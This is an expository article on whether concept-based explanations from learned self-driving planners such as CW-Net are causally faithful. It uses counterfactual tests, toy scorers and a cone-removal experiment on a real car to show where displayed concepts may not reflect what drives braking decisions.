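# Causal faithfulness of explanations from learned planners, and the counterfactual tests that check it

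## Planners, concept activations and what it means for an explanation to be faithful

A learned planner is a neural network trained to choose what a vehicle or other agent does next. In a self-driving car, it receives a description of the surrounding road and outputs a path for the next few seconds. Older driving software keeps perception, prediction and planning in separate modules, which engineers can test one at a time. Much current work combines them in a single network. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) write in *Driving the Wrong Way* that this removes the clear interfaces between modules and turns debugging into rounds of data collection and retraining guided mainly by guesswork.

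Researchers have added parts whose output people can read to make such planners easier to inspect. One system shows a label such as "approaching stopped vehicle" while the car brakes, and another prints a sentence of reasoning before it changes lanes. The label or sentence may not be the real reason for the manoeuvre, though a safety driver or an engineer will naturally read it that way. An explanation is causally faithful when it names something that produced the decision. Researchers check this with counterfactual tests, in which they change one thing, run the planner again and see whether its behaviour changes.

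Companies already claim publicly that a planner's concepts cause its actions. Motional, a self-driving company, put a planner with named concepts on a test car around Las Vegas. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, its engineer Tomov (2026) wrote, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it." Whether such a claim is true depends on where the concept sits in the planner and on what the tester changes and measures.

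### From the scene to the moving car

A planner is one part of a chain that starts with the actual road scene, including its cars, cones and people, and ends with the car moving. Perception software turns data from cameras and other sensors into a machine-readable description of the scene. An encoder, the front part of the planner network, compresses that description into a list of numbers called the internal encoding. A scorer then gives a number to each candidate trajectory, a possible path for the next few seconds, and the path with the highest score becomes the plan. A separate safety system, often a set of hand-written rules, may override the plan. Finally, a controller turns the resulting path into steering, throttle and braking.

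Planners differ in where their candidate trajectories come from. In Motzkus and Bernhard's account, Hydra-MDP scores a fixed vocabulary of trajectories. GTRS builds on it and generates candidates with a diffusion model, a network that produces samples by removing noise step by step. iPad starts from a small set of learned proposals and refines them over several rounds. The score typically combines closeness to what a human driver did with penalties for collisions, leaving the drivable road and running traffic lights, plus credit for progress. Motzkus and Bernhard look for reasons immediately before the scorer, which is a natural place to look because each candidate has its own vector of numbers there, and the scorer works from that vector.

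In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) put a planner with the same layout on Motional's car, with a backup safety system behind it. In one test the car correctly stopped for a cyclist. Tomov reports that follow-up analysis traced the braking to the backup system. The learned planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist at all, so anyone judging it only by the car's motion would have wrongly credited it with the stop.

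### A relay and a lamp

A concept activation is the number a network assigns to a named idea at a given moment. For example, "approaching stopped vehicle" might get 0.9 as the car approaches a parked van and 0.1 on an empty road. How well the number explains the planner's behavior depends on how it connects to the scorer.

Suppose an electric motor has a relay in its supply line, a switch that has to close before current can reach the motor. A small lamp is wired beside the motor and glows whenever the motor has power. The relay and the lamp both change state with the motor every time, so an onlooker could use either one to tell whether the motor has power. Only interfering with them reveals the difference, because forcing the relay open stops the motor and unscrewing the lamp does not.

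A concept layer, or concept bottleneck, passes information from a network's input to its prediction as a short list of concept values. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) build networks with two stages. The first maps the input to these values, and the second computes the prediction from them alone. One of their networks grades arthritis from knee X-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can overwrite that value, and the network then recomputes the grade. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses the same definition. In a driving planner, the concept layer sits between the encoding and the scorer.

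In a parallel concept readout, the encoding feeds both the scorer and a classifier that names concepts, but nothing runs from the classifier to the scorer. Koh and colleagues write this arrangement as c ← x → y, where x is the input, c the concept and y the prediction, and note that changing c at run time does not affect y. They also describe a hybrid in which the prediction uses both the concepts and the raw input. Editing a concept in the hybrid does affect the prediction, but the input also reaches the output directly, so the tester cannot change that concept in isolation.

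Readouts are attractive because researchers can add them to a finished network without changing it. Such a classifier is usually called a probe, and work on language models has shown that an accurate probe proves little. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the probe may have picked up something correlated with the concept, that later layers may never use what it reads, and that a flexible enough probe can score well on noise. Careful test design helps with the first problem. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) studied robot policies that follow spoken-style commands. It kept the scene and the robot's starting position fixed and changed only the instruction, from picking up the ketchup to picking up the milk, so that a probe for the instructed object could not succeed just by recognising the scene.

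A probe cannot show whether later layers use the information it detects. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested this by erasing the probed information from a language model's internal state and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting words. It concluded that high probing accuracy does not mean that later layers use the information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that the erasure has to remove all of the targeted property and leave unrelated information unchanged.

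Routing a planner's decisions through a concept layer doesn't settle whether its explanations are faithful either. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, tested the kind of concept layer that Kenny and colleagues use, on a simulated aircraft following another aircraft. The layer identified the pilots' manoeuvres with 91 and 98 percent accuracy on its two pairs of concepts. The researchers then swapped concept values between matched situations and measured how far each concept moved the controls. The two concepts active at any moment carried 50 percent of the effect, as expected if the effect were spread evenly over all four. In a car-racing game with one active concept out of three, the figure was 33 percent. All the information used to set the controls passed through the concept layer in both tasks, but half or more of the effect came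 from concepts labelled inactive. These are small simulated tasks, and Motional's planner may do better.

### Faithful, plausible, accurate, predictive

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithful explanations from plausible ones, a distinction that much later work relies on. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. They were writing about language software, and they worried about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a persuasive explanation that does not match how the model reached that prediction. A less persuasive explanation might well be safer for that judge.

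Suppose a car stops behind a parked van and the display reads "approaching stopped vehicle". Nearly everyone would find that explanation plausible because a human driver would stop for that reason, even if the planner stopped for a different one. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful.

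Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility and are not evidence of its faithfulness. They also reject agreement with human-written explanations and improvements in users' performance as evidence. To illustrate the last point, they imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the "reasons" for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users soon perform better with the highlights than without them because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model decided. Similarly, if safety drivers in a study anticipate the car's behavior better with a concept display, that is evidence that the display helps them, but it doesn't establish whether the concepts affect what the car does.

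A label can also be true of the world without explaining the planner's decision. The van is there and it is stationary, but a lamp wired beside the planner could show the same thing without having any part in the decision. Motional's car repeatedly stopped on a road with no vehicle ahead while the display showed a stopped one. That label was false about the road, but it may have described the planner correctly, which is what an engineer needs in order to fix the planner. Koh and colleagues make the same distinction when they note that their interventions change a value inside the model and not the patient. In their hypothetical case, swelling goes along with arthritis without causing it, yet a network can still use a swelling value to grade the knee, and a faithful explanation of that network would have to mention swelling.

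Prediction is easy to mistake for causation, because a label that always goes on before the car brakes seems like a cause. Rountree and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier whose "has red plumage" concept is active on every picture of a cardinal, although the classifier's answer depends on "has crest". As long as all the test birds have both features, the plumage label predicts the answer perfectly. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, find the same limit when testing driving models that write out their reasoning before producing a path. They check whether each written step fits the scene, the step before it and the path that follows. Given a perfect judge of consistency, a faithful model would pass, but so could a model that computes its path in some other way and produces matching text separately. The researchers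 conclude that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simplifies, so it will disagree with the model on some input, and Jacovi and Goldberg think that searching for single counterexamples will lead researchers to reject every method. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, and on which kinds of input. They also want this checked for networks that people call interpretable by design. Six years later, how to measure faithfulness is still unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and that the results can vary across tasks and models.

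### Interventions and three basic tests

An intervention can show whether an activation affects a planner's output or only accompanies it, which observation alone cannot do. It sets one variable by hand and leaves everything upstream unchanged, written do(x = value). In recorded drives, when the stopped-vehicle activation is high, something is usually in the road, so comparing those moments with others mixes the activation's effect with the effects of whatever accompanies it. When the activation is set by hand, it no longer depends on what is in the road, so its own effect can be measured.

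The idea behind this goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 definition Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, take as their starting point. An event E causally depends on C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. Each half of the definition corresponds to a familiar word. A cause is sufficient, in a given scene, if putting it in place would bring the behaviour about. A cause is necessary if taking it away, and nothing else, would take the behaviour away. (When two causes are each enough alone, neither is necessary, and removing them singly will miss both.)

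Write f(s) for the path that the planner chooses in scene s, and c(s) for the activation that a concept takes there.

The removal test takes an object o out of the scene and compares f(s) with f(s without o). The tester can physically remove the object, or erase it from the camera image and fill the gap with generated background (inpainting). Foutter and colleagues describe a car that changes lanes, with a fallen tree as the stated reason. If that reason is faithful, the car should drive straight on once the tree is removed.

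The concept edit keeps the scene s fixed and compares f(s) with f(s; do(c = c′)), where the tester picks c′. For any internal variable z and any measure m of the output on an input x, Mueller and colleagues give the general form as m(x) − m(x | do(z = z₂)), where z has its natural value in the first term. A sensible choice for c′ is the value c would have had without the object. Zero is easier, but Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, considers it unprincipled unless zero is the variable's default value.

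The held-concept test removes o but keeps c at its old value, and compares f(s) with f(s without o; do(c = c(s))). If the path stays the same, the concept was enough to carry the object's effect on the path. If the path changes, some of that effect bypassed the concept. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls this difference the natural direct effect, and illustrates it with a court ruling on job discrimination, which asks whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". This quantity is hard to measure in medicine because it requires observing the same patient both with and without the treatment. It is easier to measure in a planner, because the same network can be run on the same scene repeatedly.

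### A toy planner

Take a car travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stopped van. The planner has three candidate trajectories for the next four seconds. "Keep going" ends 40 metres ahead, "slow down" ends 25 metres ahead and "stop" ends 10 metres ahead. The encoding consists of two numbers. One is the activation c for "approaching stopped vehicle", which is 0.9 with the van there and 0.1 without it. The other, u, has no name; it is 1 when something narrows the road and 0 when nothing does. The scorer uses these invented formulas:

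- keep going: 10 − 10c − 3u
- slow down: 7 − 5c − 2u
- stop: 2

| Run | c | u | Keep going | Slow down | Stop | Endpoint of chosen path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van present, f(s) | 0.9 | 1 | −2 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 m |
| Removal: f(s without o) | 0.1 | 0 | 9 | 6.5 | 2 | 40 m |
| Concept edit: f(s; do(c = 0.1)) | 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 4.5 | 2 | 40 m |
| Held concept: f(s without o; do(c = 0.9)) | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 25 m |

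Removing the van moves the endpoint from 10 to 40 metres. The trajectory shift, which is the distance between the paths before and after, is therefore 30 metres, measured here at their ends. So the van caused the stop, but this result doesn't show whether the concept played a causal role. If the planner also had a parallel readout r that went from 0.9 to 0.1 as the van disappeared, r would have tracked the change of path exactly as c did.

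Editing c and r one at a time shows which of them the stop depends on. With the van still in the road, setting c to 0.1 makes the car continue for the full 40 metres, so a high c is necessary for the stop in this scene. Setting r to 0.1 changes nothing, because none of the formulas include r.

c alone is not sufficient to produce the original stop. With the van removed and c kept at 0.9, the planner chooses to slow down and ends at 25 metres, 15 metres beyond the original stop. The unnamed number, u, also contributed to that stop, so a display showing only c would give the driver one real cause and omit another.

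The shift is 30 metres through the concept and 15 metres around it, but the total is 30 metres, not 45. The effects on scores do add up. Removing the van raises the score of "keep going" by 11 points, from −2 to 9, with 8 points coming through c and 3 through u. But the planner then picks the highest score, which is not a linear operation. Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects sum to the total in linear models, but that in general the total equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change is putting the van back while c stays at 0.1. This leaves the car at 40 metres, so the total is 30 − 0 = 30 metres. A statement like "half of the effect runs through the concept" therefore means little unless its author specifies whether the effect is on scores or on paths, and which scene was the starting point.

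### Where each test enters the chain

The removal test changes the scene. The change has to pass through perception, encoding and scoring to affect the plan, so a positive result is evidence for the whole route but doesn't isolate any part of it. A concept edit is made between the encoding and the scorer, so it tests how the concept affects the chosen path, not what in the road makes the concept active. The held-concept test compares the route from the scene to the scorer through the named concept with the routes that bypass it.

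Testing each link in a causal chain separately and joining the results can fail, as Mueller shows with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. The same can happen in a planner. The van raises the concept's activation and the concept affects the path, but removing the van leaves the path unchanged because something else takes over. Dependence carries through a chain more reliably when everything passes through one intermediate point. A complete concept layer is such a point, but a single concept within it usually isn't, because of variables like u in the toy planner.

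The safety system acts after the planner, so the measured effect of an edit depends on whether the tester measures the plan or the car's movement. Suppose the toy car also has a rule-based brake that reacts directly to the van. If the tester repeats the edit that sets c to 0.1, the plan is now to keep going, but the brake stops the car anyway. The planned path shifts by 30 metres, while the path the car actually takes doesn't change.

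## A concept layer built into a driving planner

Motional's test car in Las Vegas ran a planner named CW-Net (concept-wrapper network). Kenny and colleagues posted a preprint about it in 2024, and *Nature* published the paper in September 2026. The team built CW-Net by adding a concept layer to an existing trained planner, just before the step that scores candidate trajectories.

The planner they modified is DriveIRL, described in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022). Its first two stages, which generate and check paths, are hand-written code. Only the third, which scores the paths, is learned, from more than 500 hours of human driving in Las Vegas. The learning method, inverse reinforcement learning, searches for a reward under which the recorded driving would have been the best choice. DriveIRL uses this reward as the score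 of a path.

### One candidate at a time

Kenny and colleagues divide the original planner into four parts. The scene encoder H turns the scene s into numbers. The generator G produces 146 candidate trajectories. The joint encoder E combines the encoded scene with one candidate τ, so every candidate ends up with its own vector. The reward layer R turns that vector into a score, and the planner picks the candidate with the highest one:

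τ* = argmax over τ in G(s) of R(E(H(s), τ))

CW-Net keeps H, G and E and discards R. In its place come a concept classifier C, which turns each candidate's vector into concept activations, and a new reward layer R′, which turns those activations into a score:

τ* = argmax over τ in G(s) of R′(C(E(H(s), τ)))

C runs once per candidate path, so a single scene yields 146 sets of activations. In CW-Net, "approaching stopped vehicle" is a number attached to one path, and it can differ for each of the 146. The car's display shows the values for the path the planner chose, but a safety driver who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" probably takes it as a statement about the road.

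Training changes only C and R′. The other parts stay frozen at their weights from the original planner. Training minimizes two losses. One grows when C's activations disagree with the concept labels in the training data, and the other grows when the new planner's driving decisions differ from the original planner's. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training set held 130 million examples of scenes, each with several labelled concepts.

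### Where the design came from

CW-Net draws on two earlier designs, both of which start from a trained network. One, the prototype-wrapper network (PW-Net), wraps a trained agent so that it acts on how similar its current situation is to a set of stored examples, called prototypes. A person can then read the decision as "this is like that earlier case". People have to choose and label the prototypes. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this is not feasible in every domain and tries to find the prototypes automatically.

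The other earlier method behind this design is the post-hoc concept bottleneck, which Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) introduced in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. An ordinary concept bottleneck needs concept labels throughout the training data and often predicts less accurately than an unrestricted network. To avoid both problems, their method freezes a trained network and finds a direction in its internal state for each concept. One way to find the direction for stripes is to take the network's average internal state over pictures with stripes and subtract its average over pictures without them. A small final classifier then makes predictions from how far each new input lies along these directions.

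A common variant adds a residual connection, which gives the final classifier the raw internal state as well as the concepts, like the hybrid in the previous section. This preserves the network's accuracy, but *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) notes that it weakens faithfulness to the bottleneck. CW-Net has no such connection, so its designers had to find out whether it could still drive.

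### Driving scores

Kenny and colleagues compared CW-Net with the original planner on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving, and reported a performance difference of less than 1 percent. In their own results, two error measures for starts from a standstill differ by slightly more, 1.1 and 1.3 percent, both in CW-Net's favour. None of these differences is evidence that the concept layer made the car drive worse.

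They are weaker evidence that the two planners make the same choices. Two planners can have nearly the same average error but make their mistakes in different scenes. Most recorded driving is uneventful, and only 8.4 percent of the 11-second recordings in the DriveIRL data involve approaching a stopped vehicle. A disagreement confined to an unusual kind of stop would hardly change the average, even though a safety driver most wants an explanation for unusual stops.

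A second figure, a "ranker accuracy" of 0.94 to 0.95, might measure agreement more directly, but Kenny and colleagues never define it. If it is the share of scenes in which CW-Net picks the same path as the original planner, the two planners choose different paths in five or six scenes out of every hundred. It might instead be the share of pairs of paths that CW-Net puts in the right order. With 146 candidates, each scene has 10,585 pairs, so at least 500 would be in the wrong order, and the figure wouldn't show whether those errors change which path ranks first. Accuracy might also be judged against the path closest to what the human driver did, in which case the figure doesn't measure agreement with the original planner. Even if the rate of disagreement were known, readers would also need to know how much the chosen paths differ, since many candidates differ only in slightly firmer or gentler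 braking.

Good driving scores are not evidence that a planner's concepts mean anything. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) took frozen image classifiers and replaced the learned concept directions with meaningless random ones. The final classifiers still reached competitive accuracy.

Their explanation is a piece of linear algebra. Suppose the network's internal states a all lie in a space of m dimensions, so that a = Uz, where U is a fixed matrix and z is a list of m numbers. Random concepts are then c = σ(Pa), where P is a random matrix with at least m rows and σ is a squashing function that can be undone. A final classifier can undo σ, solve for z, rebuild a exactly and apply the original network's own decision rule:

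a = U(PU)†σ⁻¹(c)

Here † marks the pseudoinverse, the matrix that solves the equations for z. The classifier has used the concept layer only to carry information, and the names given to the concepts made no difference.

CW-Net is less exposed to this than a random layer, because one of its losses ties C's activations to labels. But to copy the original planner, R′ only has to reproduce its score for each path. That takes less information than rebuilding an internal state, and small variations within a few activations could carry it.

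### The argument from construction

The case for calling CW-Net's explanations causally faithful rests on its wiring. Kenny told MIT News that the way CW-Net makes decisions "provides certain guarantees around the explanations", and Tomov contrasts it with systems that explain themselves in fluent language that may not be accurate. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. R′ computes a path's score from C's activations for that path and from nothing else.
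2. The planner chooses the path with the highest score.
3. The display shows the activations that R′ received, and not a separate estimate of them.
4. Therefore the display shows what produced the decision.

The first three steps are facts about the design, so anyone with the code can check them without a driving test. They guarantee that two candidates with equal activations get equal scores. A held-concept test that fixed every activation on every candidate would therefore find a trajectory shift of exactly zero, provided G still offered the same paths. CW-Net's scorer takes no separate input like the toy planner's unnamed number u.

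Few other explanation methods offer as much. When the explanation comes from a readout beside the scorer, or from text that a language model writes about its own driving, researchers have to show by experiment that it is connected to the behaviour at all.

The fourth step goes further than the guarantee supports. The guarantee covers the complete set of activations, over all concepts and all 146 candidates. The display shows only one candidate's activations, under labels that people assigned. It gives the real reason only if those labels are right and the activations shown are the ones that decided between this path and the others. The wiring guarantees neither. Whether a label fits its activation is a large question with its own experiments, but the difficulties with explaining the choice between paths are already visible in the architecture.

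### The old planner, and the paths it never offers

CW-Net explains a new planner, in which C and R′ replace R, the part of the original that weighed one path against another. Some descriptions don't make this clear. MIT News writes that the method translates the existing planner's reasoning into concepts "without altering the original deep learning model", which is true of H and E but not of R. The guarantee therefore applies to the new planner, and extends to the original only as far as the new one mimics it. Even when the two planners make the same decision, their reasons can differ. DriveIRL's scorer receives, among other things, the predicted time to collision along each path. The original might have braked because that time was short, while the copy brakes in the same scene because a stopped-vehicle activation is high.

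This hardly matters to a safety driver, because CW-Net drives the car. It matters more to an engineer who uses the display to debug the original planner and then ships that planner.

Concepts also play no part in deciding which paths are available. DriveIRL's generator takes the car's state, the route and the map, and produces paths with constant accelerations from −5 m/s² (hard braking) to a moderate 1.5 m/s². All of them lead back to the planned route. Suppose a van blocks the lane and the car stops behind it. If the generator offered no path round the van, that fully explains why the car didn't go round, but the concept activations don't include this information. The display would show "approaching stopped vehicle", which may explain why the car didn't drive on but not why it didn't swerve.

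DriveIRL's safety filter also influences the choice of path, and the concepts may not capture its effect. For each candidate path, the filter simulates the car following it for one second and then braking firmly while other vehicles brake hard. It removes the path if the gap to the vehicle ahead would fall below 1.5 metres. Phan-Minh and colleagues found that the filter changed the car's behaviour in simulation, cutting the collision rate from 0.003 to 0.001 and the rate of driving too close from 0.017 to 0.006. Kenny and colleagues do not state whether they kept it. If they did, CW-Net could have stopped in some cases because the filter had removed every faster path before the scorer compared the candidates. The backup system that stopped Motional's car for the cyclist is separate from this filter and acts after the planner has chosen a path.

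### Why this path and not another

Two students compete for one university place. Mathematics counts twice as much as history, and both students scored 90 in mathematics, so the one with the better history mark gets the place. Mathematics contributed most of the points to both totals but did not affect which student got the place.

A planner that scores paths can be in the same position. Take a simplified scorer that adds up two concept activations, with a weight of 1.0 for ASV ("approaching stopped vehicle") and 0.5 for SLOW. The stopping path has activations of 0.9 and 0.8, and the going path has 0.9 and 0.2. Their scores are:

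- stopping: 1.0 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.3
- going: 1.0 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.0

The planner stops, and the display reads ASV 0.9, SLOW 0.8. Anyone would conclude that the car stopped for a vehicle. ASV has the higher reading and the larger weight, and it supplied 0.9 of the 1.3 points. But it supplied 0.9 points to the losing path as well. The gap between the two scores is

1.0 × (0.9 − 0.9) + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3

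and all of it comes from SLOW. That makes for a poor explanation, since it amounts to saying that the car slowed down because it preferred the slower path.

Edits to the activations confirm this, though the result depends on where the tester makes them.

| Edit | Stopping path | Going path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.0 | Stop |
| ASV set to 0 on both paths | 0.4 | 0.1 | Stop |
| SLOW set to 0 on both paths | 0.9 | 0.9 | Tie |
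| ASV set to 0 on the stopping path only | 0.4 | 1.0 | Go |

Setting ASV to zero on both paths doesn't change the choice. Setting it to zero on the stopping path alone reverses the choice, and a tester who edited only the numbers on the display would report that ASV caused the stop. The right edit depends on what ASV represents. If it represents a fact about the road, it is equally true whichever path the car takes, and the tester should change it on all candidate paths at once. If it represents something a particular path would do, such as bring the car close to a stopped vehicle, changing it on one path makes sense.

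Each example in CW-Net's training data comes with 141 extra trajectories, and Kenny and colleagues do not state whether the labels differ between the candidate trajectories of one scene. Phan-Minh and colleagues define tags with some of the same names, and they apply each tag to a whole recorded drive. A drive counts as ASV if the car was moving towards a stopped vehicle ahead and came within 10 metres of it, and as slow if the car was travelling at less than 2.64 metres per second. These tags describe what the human driver did, so it is unclear how they would apply to paths the driver didn't take.

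If all the candidates in a scene share one set of labels, a classifier that reproduced those labels perfectly would give all 146 paths the same activations. R′ would then give every path the same score, and the planner would have no basis for choosing among them. CW-Net does choose, and drives about as well as the original, so under shared labels every choice would depend on the errors in C's activations relative to their labels. A more accurate classifier would therefore explain less about why the car took one path over another. Separate labels for each path would avoid this problem, but the display would need different wording, because "approaching stopped vehicle" would describe a possible future rather than the road ahead.

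The training of the original scorer shows the same dependence on differences. Under DriveIRL's method, the probability of choosing a path τ* with reward r(τ*) is

P(τ*) = exp r(τ*) / Σ exp r(τ)

where the sum runs over all the candidates. Adding the same amount to every reward multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, and the probability stays as it was. Whatever a concept contributes equally to all the paths in a scene has no effect on the choice.

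### When concepts interact

The example above uses a scorer that only adds. R′ is a network of several layers, so the effect of one concept can depend on the value of another, and a concept with the same activation on every path can still decide the outcome. Consider a different invented scorer:

score = SLOW × (ASV − 0.5)

This rule rewards slowness when a stopped vehicle is likely and penalizes it when the road is clear, which is sensible driving. With the same activations as before, the stopping path scores 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and the going path scores 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the car stops. Setting ASV to zero on both paths changes the scores to −0.4 and −0.1, so the car keeps going. The stop therefore depended on ASV, even though ASV was the same on both paths.

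The two scorers make the same choice from the same activations, and the display looks the same with either. In the first car the stopped-vehicle concept has no effect on the choice, while in the second it causes the stop, as the driver supposes. Tomov's statement that a given concept triggered the braking would be true only of the second car, although the argument from construction applies equally to both. An engineer could find out which kind of scorer R′ resembles in a given scene by editing the concept on all 146 candidates and rerunning the last layer, which takes very little computing because H, G and E don't have to run again.

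Showing a second path on the display would help, but someone would have to choose it. The runner-up is often a poor choice. DriveIRL's generator varies the acceleration in steps, so when the car brakes firmly, the runner-up may be a slightly softer brake. Comparing the two would explain why the car braked this hard, but not why it braked at all. A passenger who asks why the car stopped usually wants to know why it didn't carry on, so the useful comparison is with the best path that keeps going. With an additive scorer, the display could then list how much each concept contributed to the difference in score. With a scorer like R′, there is no single correct way to divide that difference among concepts that interact, so the engineer has to rely on edits instead.

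### The parallel variant

Kenny and colleagues also describe a version of CW-Net that leaves the original planner unchanged. R still scores the paths, while C reads concepts from the same vectors in parallel, without affecting the scores. This version suits a company that has already tested its planner, because the company does not need to compare a modified copy with the original or interpret the ranker's accuracy.

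It also gives up the first step of the argument from construction, and with it the concept edit. Koh and colleagues fitted probes to ordinary networks, but even where a probe predicted a concept well, they could not tell how to alter the network's internal state to change only that concept. The probes were also less accurate, with an average correlation between predicted and true concept values of 0.72, compared with 0.84 in networks trained with a bottleneck.

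Kenny and colleagues defend the variant by citing LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods that also explain a finished model from the outside. Engineers do rely on explanations that play no part in the decision. But the comparison makes the parallel readout look better than it is, because LIME and SHAP build their explanations from the model's responses. LIME makes many small changes to an input, records how the model's output responds, and fits a simple model to those responses. SHAP divides an output among the inputs according to how much the output changes as each one joins the others. Critics dispute how faithful the resulting explanations are, but replacing the model would change them.

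C never receives R's output. If an engineer replaced R with a scorer that scored paths at random, C would still assign the same activations to every candidate. The car would start taking strange paths, and the display would still list concepts for each one as though they were the reasons it was chosen.

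## Removing the cone: tests on a real car

Kenny and colleagues tested CW-Net on a closed course and a private lot, with three people in the car. The safety driver switched on self-driving mode at the start of each run and took over if the car drove unsafely. A support engineer ran the software and set the destinations, and a researcher directed the tests. A screen showed a map with the detected objects, the planned path in green, and the concept activations as percentages. The planner was early and experimental, with what Tomov calls "notable gaps", so the car made some odd stops that the crew had to explain.

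### The stop beside the cone

At one place the car kept stopping next to a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. But the display showed that the activation for "approaching stopped vehicle" (ASV) peaked shortly before the car came to rest, although there was no vehicle ahead. Kenny and colleagues proposed that the planner stopped because it had matched the scene to training examples of stopped vehicles.

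The crew then took the cone away and drove the same stretch again. The car stopped in the same place, and ASV rose as before. Kenny's team concluded that the test had confirmed their hypothesis that the planner had wrongly detected a stopped vehicle and braked for it. Tomov writes that the explanation also helped the researchers fix the fault, but he doesn't describe the repair.

The second run refutes the driver's theory. The car stopped just the same without the cone, so it didn't need the cone to stop there. (To find out whether a cone could stop it on some other stretch, the crew would have to put one there.) Because the cone was physically gone, the result covers every way it might have caused the stop. For instance, perception might have mistaken it for a parked car, or a safety rule might have treated it as an obstacle. In either case, the car should have driven on once the cone was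 gone.

The planner may never have received any information about cones. Phan-Minh and colleagues describe DriveIRL's input as a map, a route and a set of road users such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians, each with a type, a bounding box and a speed. If the planner on the test car worked from similar input, the driver's theory was unlikely from the start, so refuting it does little to support any one alternative.

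### What 1.12 and 1.6 measure

Kenny and colleagues compared the ASV and speed curves from the two runs to show that the runs were alike. They report distances of 1.12 for ASV and 1.6 for speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events. They call these distances "similarities", but a smaller number means a closer match.

The ordinary L2 distance between two curves is the square root of the sum of their squared differences at each moment. It works badly when the same event happens slightly earlier in one run. Suppose ASV is 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 in the first run and 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 in the second. The peaks are equally high, but the distance is 0.99 because each peak is compared with a low value in the other run.

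Time-warping stretches or squeezes the curves before comparing them. The usual method matches every reading in one run with one or more readings in the other, keeping them in order and pairing start with start and end with end. It chooses the matching with the smallest total difference. In the example, the two peaks line up and the distance falls to zero. Warping therefore removes differences in when the peak came or how long it lasted, but not in its height, so a second run in which ASV reached only 0.3 would still count as different.

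That is a sensible way to check whether the car did the same thing twice, but it discards timing, which matters for determining what caused the stop. If the ASV curves and the speed curves are warped separately, both distances could be small even if ASV peaked before the braking began in one run and after it in the other.

Even within a single run, it is unclear whether the peak came before the braking. The preprint reports the peak shortly before the car stopped, but the car may already have been braking by then. For example, a car braking from 5 metres per second at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds to stop, so a peak one second before standstill would come 1.5 seconds after braking began.

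Braking might itself raise ASV. The features that Phan-Minh and colleagues compute for each candidate path include the car's own speed and its positions over the past second. People slow down as they approach a stopped vehicle, so low and falling speeds are probably common in the training examples with that label. A car that slows for some other reason would then produce similar features, which would raise ASV. The planner replans many times during one approach, so an activation can be both an effect of earlier braking and a cause of later braking.

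The comparison with random events is also a weak test. Two random moments from a drive might pair a car cruising at 10 metres per second with one standing still, and almost any two stops would look alike by comparison. Stops at other places and for other reasons would make a better baseline. If those also came out at 1 or 2 after warping, the figures would show only that the car braked to a halt both times.

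It is also hard to see how the figure of 200 could apply to ASV. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so an L2 distance above 200 would require more than 40,000 matched pairs of readings, far more than a few seconds of driving can supply. Perhaps the team left out the square root, compared the classifier's raw outputs, which have no upper limit, or meant the 200 for speed alone. The basic observation, that the car stopped twice in the same place and ASV went up both times, does not depend on this figure.

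### Other ways to get the same stop

The table lists four suspected causes of that observation and what an engineer should expect to see under each. The last column refers to an experiment in which the engineer overwrites ASV with a low value while the car approaches the same spot.

| Suspected cause | Car's behaviour with the cone removed | ASV with the cone removed | Path the planner asks for | Car's behaviour with ASV overwritten |
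|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cone | Drives on | Stays low, if the cone had raised it | Keeps going | Drives on, if the cone acts through ASV |
| ASV, raised by something else at that spot | Stops | Peaks | Stops | Drives on |
| The generator offers no path that keeps going | Stops | May peak | Stops | Stops |
| A safety system reacting to something else | Stops | May peak | Keeps going, at least at first | Stops |
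| What the crew found | Stopped | Peaked | No comparison given | No test reported |

The removal test rules out the first row and leaves the other three.

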